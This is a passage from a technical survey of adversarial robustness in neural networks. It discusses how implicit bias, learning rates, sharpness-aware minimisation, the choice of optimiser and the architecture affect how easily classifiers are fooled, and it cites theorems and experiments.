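Vardi and colleagues compare this network with a second one that has no biases and shorter weights, wⱼ = xⱼ/d, but gives every training example the same score as the first. On each example, all the other neurons are exactly at their thresholds, so a perturbation can switch on every neuron of the opposite class at once. A third network has just two neurons, one with weights proportional to the sum of the positive inputs and the other with weights proportional to the sum of the negative inputs. The table compares the three networks on 3,332 orthogonal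 inputs of length 100, half with each label.

| Network | Sum of squared parameters | Smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, biases of −1 | 6,665 | 50 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 67 | 2.4 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 1.6 | 1.7 |

All three give every training example a score of exactly 1 or −1. The sums are calculated after rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to equal length, which leaves the function unchanged and minimises the sum.

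The most robust network is the worst of the three, by a factor of about 4,000, on the measure that gradient descent favours. Its biases contribute most of the sum. Because the inputs are long, a weight vector of length 0.02 can produce the right score, while a bias of −1 is 50 times larger in magnitude. Sharing one neuron among many examples reduces the sum further. A small change to the biases of the two-neuron network turns it into a KKT point, with a sum of 1.5 and the same distance of 1.7 to the boundary.

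The maximum-margin linear classifier on this data also has a margin of √(10,000/3,332), or about 1.7. In this example, the implicit bias has led to a network only as robust as a linear model, although the same architecture, given enough neurons, could be almost thirty times as robust.

### One perturbation for every example

The two-neuron network is only one KKT point, and gradient flow might reach others. Vardi and colleagues prove that none of them is robust. Let m be the number of training examples, q the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, and c the smaller class's share of the examples. Their theorem assumes that

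m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(q + 1)).

Then for every KKT network, whatever its width, a single perturbation z = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, for some η > 0, can flip the classification of every training example. Subtracting z from any positive example lowers its score to −1 or less, and adding z to any negative example raises its score to at least 1. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m)/c.

The proof follows what happens to a positive example as z is subtracted:

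1. Every training example starts with yᵢf(xᵢ) exactly equal to 1. An example with a higher value would have λᵢ = 0, so its score would come entirely from its small inner products with other inputs. Some other input would then need such a large coefficient that its own value also exceeded 1, which would force that coefficient to be zero.
2. No positive neuron becomes more active. Its weights contain positive examples with positive coefficients and negative examples with negative ones, so they point broadly along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and subtracting z moves the input the other way.
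3. Every negative neuron moves towards activity. Some may start below their thresholds, where a small change has no effect on the output. The first part of z brings them all to the threshold or above it, and the rest lowers the score by at least 2.

The perturbation can be short because it contains a little of every training input. If the inputs are orthogonal, taking a small step along each of m inputs moves a total distance proportional to √m but changes the score in proportion to m. Small changes to thousands of pixels defeat a linear classifier for the same reason. The robust network avoids this because, near each training example, its score depends on only one of these m directions.

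The theorem is more useful for orders of magnitude than for exact distances. For the 3,332 orthogonal inputs above, √(d/m)/c is about 3.5, but the proof's constant is about 25, which gives a bound of 88. This is larger than the perturbations the robust network withstands, so the bound does not show that the trained network is more fragile. Setting q = 0 in the proof's formula for η reduces the figure to about 8.7. As d and the number of orthogonal examples grow in proportion, the robust network withstands perturbations that grow as √d, while the size of the perturbation needed to fool the trained network stays bounded.

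Since z depends only on the training data, the same perturbation works against every two-layer network that gradient flow can reach on that data. Vardi and colleagues connect this to two known properties of adversarial examples: one perturbation can often fool a network on many images, and perturbations made for one network often fool another. These properties support their explanation but do not rule out others, because networks that rely on the same non-robust features for some other reason would also share adversarial examples.

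The condition on m restricts the theorem to very small training sets. When d = 10,000 and inputs point in random directions, a dozen inputs typically include a pair with an inner product of about 250, which limits the theorem to no more than about a dozen examples. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger training sets, with up to 1,000 dimensions and d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 at the largest size. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted label of every example whose score was within 10% of the smallest, a group that included at least 92% of the examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

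These experiments suggest that the size limit comes from the proof technique rather than the phenomenon. But the labels were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would apply to new inputs. Training also went far beyond ordinary practice, continuing with a steadily increasing learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

### Accurate on new inputs, and still fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, by Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), extends the result to new inputs and larger training sets. The data fall into k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each example is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. The limit now applies mainly to the number of clusters, so there can be many more examples than dimensions.

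With at least k(ln d)² training examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability, any KKT network classifies almost all new inputs correctly. This holds even if the network has far more parameters than examples, so the implicit bias prevents harmful overfitting. But a single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k), along the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres, changes the prediction on almost all new inputs. A network with one neuron per cluster would be just as accurate and withstand perturbations up to √d/8.

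Frei and colleagues also consider a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, this classifier too is accurate on new inputs, and fooling it takes a perturbation on the order of √d. The fragility therefore cannot come from the data or from requiring accuracy on clean inputs, unlike in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues.

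The assumptions are still demanding. At d = 10,000 with orthogonal centres, they allow at most 26 clusters when σ = 0.01 and none when σ = 1. With 26 clusters, √(d/k) is about 20 even before multiplying by the theorem's constant, but the robust network is only guaranteed to tolerate perturbations of size up to 12.5. The proved gap therefore appears only in much higher dimensions. The assumptions also make the data linearly separable, although Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, where no linear classifier would work.

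### Feature averaging and finer labels

The theorems about KKT points describe the limit of infinitely long training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse gradient descent over a finite number of steps on similar data with exactly orthogonal cluster centres. They fix the outgoing weights and train only the hidden layer, starting from very small random weights.

After on the order of 1/η steps, where η is now the learning rate, the weights of every positive neuron are close to an equally weighted sum of all the positive cluster centres. The weights of every negative neuron are likewise close to an equally weighted sum of the negative centres. The network is then nearly the two-neuron network in the table, with cluster centres in place of single examples. Its clean accuracy is close to 100%, and its robust accuracy is close to zero for perturbations on the order of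 √(d/k). The fragility thus appears early and does not require impractically long training.

The proof requires d to be at least on the order of k¹⁰, which for ten clusters would mean about ten billion dimensions if the constant were 1. The averaging seems to need far fewer dimensions, since Li and colleagues observed it with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, using 1,000 examples and 100 training steps.

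More detailed labels can provably remove the problem. Suppose we train the network to predict which of the k clusters an input belongs to, then add up its probabilities separately for the positive and negative clusters to choose between the original two classes. Gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier withstands perturbations on the order of √d, which is the best possible up to a constant.

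Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but remains fragile, because each of its neurons responds to its own cluster and, less strongly, to all the others in the same class. Finer labels therefore do not guarantee robustness, which also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent. On the same inputs, gradient descent can produce a fragile or a robust network, depending on the labels.

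To test this on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and divided the MNIST digits into odd and even. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, with either the two merged labels or the original ten, and compared the models on the two-class task. The models trained on ten labels had higher accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks on both datasets. This evidence is useful because the theory does not cover residual networks, which are deep and not homogeneous. However, PGD was the only attack in this comparison, so gradient masking could explain part of the difference.

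Finer labels are also far from a complete defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits with a separate label for each of the ten, and FGSM still fooled it on most images. Each digit or object class may contain further clusters that the labels do not distinguish, and according to the theory, gradient descent would average those too.

### Changing the activation function

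Min and Vidal (2024) keep the two-class labels and change the neurons instead. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, they replace the ReLU with a polynomial version, in which neuron j outputs

max(0, wⱼ·x)^p / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, the activation is an ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and wⱼ. A larger p therefore reduces a neuron's response to inputs that are not closely aligned with wⱼ.

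The change matters most at the start of training. When the initial weights are tiny, neurons first rotate and only later grow. Each cluster centre of the neuron's own class attracts it with a strength proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the power p − 1. Take a positive neuron whose cosines with two positive centres are 0.6 and 0.3:

- With p = 1, both centres attract it equally, so it turns towards their average.
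- With p = 2, the attractions are in the ratio 2 to 1. The neuron's direction already has this ratio, so the balance between the two centres does not change.
- With p = 3, the ratio is 4 to 1, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

Min and Vidal calculate how robustness depends on what the neurons learn when the K cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1. If the neurons learn class averages, the classifier fails at perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K. If they learn individual centres and p is at least 2, it withstands perturbations up to about √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two centres. Going from ten clusters to a hundred lowers the first limit from 0.32 to 0.10 and leaves the second unchanged.

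These limits apply to two classifiers that Min and Vidal write down explicitly. In their 2024 paper, they conjecture but do not prove that training reaches the first when p = 1 and the second when p is 3 or somewhat more. They do prove that neurons have the corresponding preferences early in training. Li and colleagues have since proved the ReLU half of the conjecture for networks with fixed outgoing weights. Smorodinsky and colleagues report that Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust polynomial networks on clustered data.

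In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found that networks with p = 1 learned the two class averages, while those with p = 3 learned all ten cluster centres and were much more robust. They then trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using Adam and ordinary initial weights. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with the ReLU.

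The explanation is less clear for real digits than for the simulations, because the neurons did not learn individual digits. However, their responses to the training images varied along more independent directions as p increased, and Min and Vidal suggest this explains the improvement. The attack on the odd–even classifiers was the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. A polynomial activation has almost no gradient near a neuron's threshold, so this kind of attack could miss useful directions. The polynomial networks also did better in further tests with other attacks on the usual ten-digit task. All of these networks had a single trained hidden layer, so the results do not show that the same activation would help a deep image classifier.

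### A robust limit, approached slowly

The implicit bias does not always lead to fragile ReLU networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues study perhaps the smallest interesting case, with two training points on a line, at −1 and 1 with opposite labels, and the network

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

Once both points are correctly classified, gradient flow converges in direction to a network whose boundary is at 0, the most robust position. Each example ends up with its own neuron. This is consistent with the results for clusters, where robustness falls as more clusters share a neuron.

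Gradient descent with a small fixed learning rate has the same limit but approaches it very slowly. After t steps, the gap between the actual and the best margin is proportional to 1/ln t for almost every starting point. Late in training, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial parameters and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only as ln t, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Standard initialisation sets both biases to zero, which puts the boundary in the best position as soon as the weights have the right signs. If the weights have unequal magnitudes, early training then pushes the boundary away, and it takes a very long time to return.

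Smorodinsky and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starting points, and 2,368 runs reached a low loss. They calculate that the numerator ends up at 1 or more in about 10% of these successful runs. In those cases, the denominator must reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

This is the first proved lower bound of its kind for a non-linear network, but the margin lost in practice is small in this example. After 100,000 steps at the experiments' learning rate of 0.05, the denominator is about 10. The boundary is then about 0.1 from its best position when the numerator is 1, and about 0.04 away in a typical run, so the network has at least 90% of the best margin either way. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, without proving it, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster because they can contain this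 small network. On the orthogonal data above, a KKT network has less than a fifth of the robust network's tolerance even after infinitely long training, so faster convergence alone would not make it robust.

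## Learning rates, flat minima and sharpness-aware training

The theory of ReLU networks mostly assumes infinitely small training steps. In practice the steps are much larger, which also gives training an implicit preference for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers have suspected that flat minima also make a network harder to fool. The evidence supports only a weak version of this claim. Training that seeks flatness often protects against very small perturbations without reducing clean accuracy, but a network at a flat minimum can still be easy to fool.

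### Weight and input perturbations in one linear layer

Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Perturbing the input by δ changes the output from Wx to Wx + Wδ. Perturbing the weights by V changes it to Wx + Vx. The effect is the same if Vx = Wδ, and the smallest V that achieves this is

V = (Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖².

An input perturbation δ changes the layer's output at x exactly as a weight change of size ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖ would. This size is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. An input perturbation 1% as long as x therefore has the same effect as some weight change no larger than 1% of ‖W‖. Later layers receive only this layer's output, so the argument applies to the first layer of any network. If no weight change up to that size raises the loss on x by much, no input change of 1% does either.

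In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) use this structure to show that the norm of the input gradient is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times the norm of the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights W. They conclude that if a network's output changes slowly with its weights, it also changes slowly with its input.

One weakness of this argument is that V depends on x. Researchers usually measure flatness on the average training loss, with the same weight change applied to all examples, whereas an attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image. Suppose a weight change raises the loss on one CIFAR-10 image by 5, enough to misclassify it, and doesn't change the loss on the other 49,999 training images. The average loss then rises by only 0.0001, so a minimum can be flat on average and still be sharp for individual images.

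The size of the perturbation also matters. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about 6% of the length of an image whose pixel values are typically around 0.5. Sharpness is a second derivative, so it describes the loss only for much smaller changes.

### The edge of stability

Near a minimum, the loss along the sharpest direction is roughly ½λt², where λ is the sharpness and t is the distance from the minimum. Gradient descent with learning rate η replaces t with (1 − ηλ)t at each step. This shrinks t if λ is below 2/η. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.01 rules out minima with sharpness above 200, and 0.1 rules out those above 20.

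In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that when gradient descent trains a neural network, sharpness typically rises to about the stability limit, 2/η, and then hovers there. They called this regime the edge of stability. If sharpness goes well above the limit, the oscillations grow, the loss briefly spikes, and the weights can end up in a flatter region.

Learning rates well below the limit have a similar but milder effect. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) shows that, to second order in η, a gradient descent step on L follows the smooth path of gradient flow on the modified loss L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. Training therefore avoids steep regions, and does so more strongly at larger learning rates.

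Random batches strengthen the preference for flatness. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random noise added to the labels. The strength of the implicit regularisation is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size, and increases further as sharpness approaches 2/η.

However, the flatter minimum may be the same function with its weights rescaled. Consider a network with two weights, f(x) = uvx, trained with the loss ½(uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum, and its sharpness is u² + v², which is about 16 at (4, ¼) and 2 at (1, 1). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at either pair. With η = 0.5, the sharpness limit of 2/η falls to 4, which rules out (4, ¼). The larger learning rate leads to a flatter minimum, but the function is f(x) = x in both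 cases.

### From flat weights to stable explanations

Mehrpanah and colleagues combine the edge of stability with a version of the one-layer bound that covers every layer. They start from an earlier result for SGD with squared error: at a minimum where SGD is stable, the eigenvalues of the weight Hessian add up to at most 2/η. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is, on average, at most that sum divided by a factor c, so

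input curvature ≤ 2/(ηc).

The factor c is a sum of non-negative terms, one per layer. The first layer contributes ‖x‖²/‖W‖², which is the square of the one-layer relation. Both Hessians are approximations that omit the second derivatives of the network's scores, on the grounds that these matter little once predictions are confident.

The result requires a smooth loss, training close to convergence, and a c that does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the last condition on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where c rose with the learning rate. They warn that the relationship may fail early in training and for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

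Even under these assumptions, the argument shows only that a higher learning rate η lowers an upper bound on input curvature. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the bound from 20/c to 10/c, but the curvature itself could still rise from 5/c to 6/c without violating the inequalities. The evidence that curvature falls in practice comes from experiments.

The experiments measure how stable explanations are. An explanation is a map, usually built from the input gradient, that shows which pixels most affect a prediction. The sensitivity score is the largest change in the map's direction that a small perturbation can cause, on a scale from 0 to about 2. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on Imagenette, a small set of natural photographs. The relative times for adversarial training and SAM come from counting forward and backward passes.

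| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of explanations | Time relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 1 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 1 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | about 4 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | about 2 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | about 2 |

A high learning rate made explanations about as stable as the explicit penalty did, in roughly a quarter of the time. The scores vary widely, with a spread of 0.5 around the baseline's 0.61. On a vision transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate patches of an image to one another, the score improved less, from 0.11 to 0.07. Using one high learning rate throughout made the transformer unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues trained its final layer at a tenth of the rate used for the rest. Explanations built from the attention weights did not reliably improve.

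None of these scores measures how hard it is to change the predicted class. A linear classifier has the same input gradient direction everywhere, so its explanations are perfectly stable. Yet the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 99% of perturbed digits. A large gradient lets a small perturbation change the class even if the gradient is constant.

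### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to improve clean accuracy. It minimises

max L(w + v) over all weight changes v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ,

where w is the vector of weights and ρ is the perturbation budget in weight space. Finding the exact maximum would be too expensive, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient of the batch loss with respect to the weights.
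2. Move the weights a distance ρ along that gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new position.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

A SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. At a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, the worst weight change of size ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ. Damian and colleagues point out that SAM therefore penalises the same sharpness λ that a large learning rate limits.

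*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAM also improves adversarial robustness. The table shows the results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. AutoAttack used an ℓ2 budget of 32/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
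| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training, ε = 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training, ε = 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |

SAM more than doubled the robust accuracy of SGD and slightly improved clean accuracy. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain in robustness, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Zhang and colleagues propose using SAM instead of adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. The last row weakens their case, because adversarial training with a small budget had more than twice SAM's robust accuracy and lost only 4.4 points of clean accuracy relative to SAM, compared with 14.5 points for the larger budget.

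The attack budget is also very small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, an ℓ2 perturbation of 32/255 changes each value by about half a step on the 256-level scale. In the ℓ∞ norm, Zhang and colleagues tested a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. SAM's benefit shrinks quickly as the budget grows. An earlier version of the work, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), also reports results for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-100. Doubling the budget reduced robust accuracy from 28.3% to 6.5% with SAM and from 13.6% to 1.7% with ordinary training. The robust accuracy of a network adversarially trained at 2/255 fell only from 60.3% to 50.6%.

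On CIFAR-10, SAM with ρ = 0.4 reached 51.8% accuracy under the ℓ2 AutoAttack, compared with 31.7% for SGD and 84.8% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Two tables in the paper give different accuracies for SAM with ρ = 0.3, 47.8% and 57.8%. The lower figure is almost certainly correct. It fits the paper's average over seven attacks, whereas 57.8% would mean that AutoAttack was weaker than plain PGD at the same budget, which reduced accuracy to 53.5%.

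The gain also depends on the network. In a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 31.7% to 43.6% for the 18-layer residual network, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider one and from 21.3% to 24.2% for a vision transformer. Evidence beyond images is limited, but for a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

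### A calculation with robust and non-robust features

To explain these results, Zhang and colleagues argue that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features. They return to the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, where p is the accuracy of the strong feature, n the number of weak features and η the size of their mean (not the learning rate). They measure the weight on the strong feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones, and derive three formulas for it:

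- standard training: R = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη);
- adversarial training with ℓ∞ budget ε < η: R · η/(η − ε);
- SAM with a small weight budget ε: about R · (1 + ⅔ε²).

With p = 0.9, n = 100, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, standard training gives R = (ln 9)/40, or about 0.0549. Adversarial training doubles R to 0.110, while SAM raises it only to 0.0553.

The values of ε in adversarial training and SAM are not comparable. In adversarial training, ε = 0.1 lets the attacker remove half the mean of every weak feature. In SAM, the same ε changes the weight on the strong feature by less than 2%, because that weight is about 5.5 on a scale where each weak feature has weight 1. According to the formula, SAM would need ε ≈ 1.2 to match the adversarial result, which is too large for an approximation that assumes a small ε.

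The formula for SAM also appears to overstate the gain. Its derivation replaces the factor exp(−w²/2n) with exp(−w²), where w is the weight on the strong feature. Restoring the missing 2n changes the relative gain from ⅔ε² to ε²/(3n). In the example, SAM's result is then 0.0549, the same as for standard training to four decimal places.

Even the published formula implies almost no gain in robustness from SAM. If the attacker changes only the weak features, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, robust accuracy in this model is 91.3% after standard training and 93.0% after adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy from 98.8% to 98.1%. With the published formula's weight for SAM, robust accuracy rises by only about 0.03 percentage points. The theorem that SAM favours the robust feature still holds, but an effect this small does not explain a gain of 14 points over SGD on CIFAR-100.

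### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Flatness can also come from confidence, which makes it an unreliable sign of robustness. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. They split a network into a feature extractor φ and a final linear layer with weights W, and apply the one-layer argument to the final layer. If φ has Lipschitz constant K, an input perturbation of length d changes the features by at most Kd, which has the same effect as a small change to W. Their bound on the resulting rise in loss grows with the relative sharpness

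κ = ‖W‖² ‖φ(x)‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. A smaller κ keeps the loss nearly constant over a larger region around x, but the guaranteed region stays limited in size even as κ approaches zero.

The sum over classes depends only on how confident the network is, so a confident mistake looks as flat as a confident correct answer. With two classes, the sum is 0.48 when the network gives one class a probability of 60%, and 0.02 when it gives one class 99%.

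Walter and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by multiplying the final-layer weights of trained networks by factors of up to 50. This makes the predictions more confident and the loss flatter around most inputs. At the largest factor, the loss stayed almost constant along the path of a weak attack and then rose sharply. But rescaling the output scores does not move the decision boundary, so the same adversarial examples still fool the network. Rescaling can also cause gradient masking, as in the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined.

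They also tracked relative sharpness during a ten-step ℓ∞ PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness rose, peaked near the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, and then fell almost to zero as the loss kept rising. The adversarial examples ended up in wide, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

Even the local guarantee needs a correction. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the guarantee's proof wrongly drops a gradient term. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual examples usually are not. In the paper's counterexample, three training examples share the input x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The training loss is lowest when the network gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99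 then raises the loss on an example with label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows.

Opazo's repaired bound keeps the gradient. If the features change by a distance d, the loss rises by at most

d‖g‖ + D²d²/8,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. In tests on five residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the omitted gradient term was typically about ten times the curvature term when d was 0.1% of the length of the feature vector. Low curvature therefore does not guarantee robustness even close to the input, unless the gradient is small too.

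Another flaw of the measure κ is that adding the same vector to the weights of every class can make κ arbitrarily large without changing the predicted probabilities. Opazo removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weight vector before calculating κ.

Some kinds of data augmentation also flatten the loss, so they provide a further test. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image. AugMix produced flatter minima on all three measures they used. Error under an ℓ2 PGD attack fell from 77.67% to 70.68%, but error under an ℓ∞ attack, already almost total, rose from 98.48% to 99.57%.

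Flatness tracks robustness more closely when measured on the adversarial loss. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) compares many adversarially trained networks and finds that the more robust ones tend to lie in flatter regions of that loss. The paper examines how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones. Because all the networks were trained on perturbed inputs, the comparison does not show that flatness could replace adversarial training.

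### Why SGD is often more robust than Adam

The choice between two ordinary optimisers can affect robustness almost as much as using SAM. Zhang and colleagues found that SGD had 8 points more robust accuracy than Adam on CIFAR-100 and nearly 18 points more on CIFAR-10 (31.7% against 13.9%). Clean accuracy differed by less than a point on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the gap in robust accuracy between Adam and SGD was about a third of the gap between Adam and SAM.

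In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) attribute the difference to frequencies in natural images that do not help to reduce the training loss. When they corrupted images in narrow bands of these irrelevant frequencies, networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, another adaptive optimiser, lost much more accuracy than those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

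A linear model suggests why networks trained with Adam can be less robust than those trained with gradient descent. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 1 with respect to the weight on a useful frequency and 0.001 with respect to the weight on a nearly useless one. Gradient descent moves the second weight a thousand times less than the first. Sign descent, which Adam often resembles, moves both by the same amount. The larger second weight adds almost nothing to clean accuracy but gives an attacker another way to change the score.

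Ma and colleagues also found that deep networks trained with SGD had noticeably smaller Lipschitz constants than those trained with Adam or RMSProp. Their theory applies less directly, since it mostly covers linear models and replaces the adaptive optimisers with sign descent.

The advantage of SGD may depend on the data. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained on Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent learned a linear boundary with a smaller margin than necessary, while Adam learned more varied features and a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam was also more accurate on new inputs and under some shifts in the data, but these tests did not include adversarial attacks. The result for gradient descent resembles the averaging of cluster centres that makes ReLU networks fragile, so Adam could be more robust on data of this kind.

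## What the architecture contributes

An architecture might make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool, or it might help a network benefit more from adversarial training. There is little sign of the first effect at the perturbation budgets most benchmarks use. Networks differ widely in how much they gain from adversarial training, but much of that difference may come from their size and training recipe.

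### Robustness with and without adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared published models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The models included ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and Swin-B and Swin-L, the base and large versions of a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. The attack, AutoAttack, used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

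| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Mean ℓ1 norm of input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.4% | 0.0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B | ordinary | 84.8% | 0.0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L | ordinary | 86.1% | 0.0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

Without adversarial training, all three networks scored zero. An ordinarily trained Swin-B scored zero even at 1/255, a single step on the 256-level scale. Adversarial training made the input gradients 50 to 100 times smaller, a far larger change than any difference between the architectures.

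Networks that all score zero at the usual attack budget can still differ under weaker attacks. At the much smaller ℓ2 budget that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, their ordinarily trained wide residual network had almost twice the robust accuracy of their vision transformer. Architecture therefore has some effect on the robustness of undefended networks, but the effect disappears well before the budget reaches its usual size.

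The adversarially trained networks differ by up to 25 points. However, different groups trained the ResNet-50 and the Swin models, using different recipes, and the Swin models have several times as many parameters.

### Random networks are already fragile

Theorists have found small adversarial perturbations in untrained networks. The simplest case is a linear classifier f(x) = w·x whose d weights are random, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For an input x with Euclidean norm √d, the score is typically about 1 in magnitude, and w also has norm about 1. The decision boundary is therefore about 1 away from x, which is ‖x‖/√d.

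This distance equals the root-mean-square value of the pixels. If the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image are typically around 0.5, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 is enough. That is less than 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm and almost exactly 128/255, a common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

The same estimate holds for a non-linear network if its input gradient barely changes on the way to the boundary. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved this for random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Up to logarithmic factors, following the gradient for a distance of ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the score.

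*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for narrow layers in the two-layer case. With smooth units and inputs of length √d, the score and the length of the gradient are both about 1, while the largest curvature is about 1/√d. Moving a distance of 1 therefore changes the gradient by roughly 2% when d = 3,072, so a single gradient step crosses the decision boundary. For ReLU units, one fixed direction produces adversarial examples for almost any input. These results support Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly.

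*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. It also showed that the result requires some limit on depth. If the depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, no small perturbation changes the sign of a random network's output, but this robustness is useless because the network gives nearly every input almost the same score.

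Convolution does not remove the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in random convolutional networks, one gradient step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to produce an adversarial example with probability at least 95%. The proof covers smooth activations, a fixed depth and layers that do not widen too much. It uses a Fourier transform to split each convolution into small independent blocks, then shows that none of them stretches its input by more than a constant factor. This keeps the input gradient nearly constant along the step. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would.

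### From random weights to trained ones

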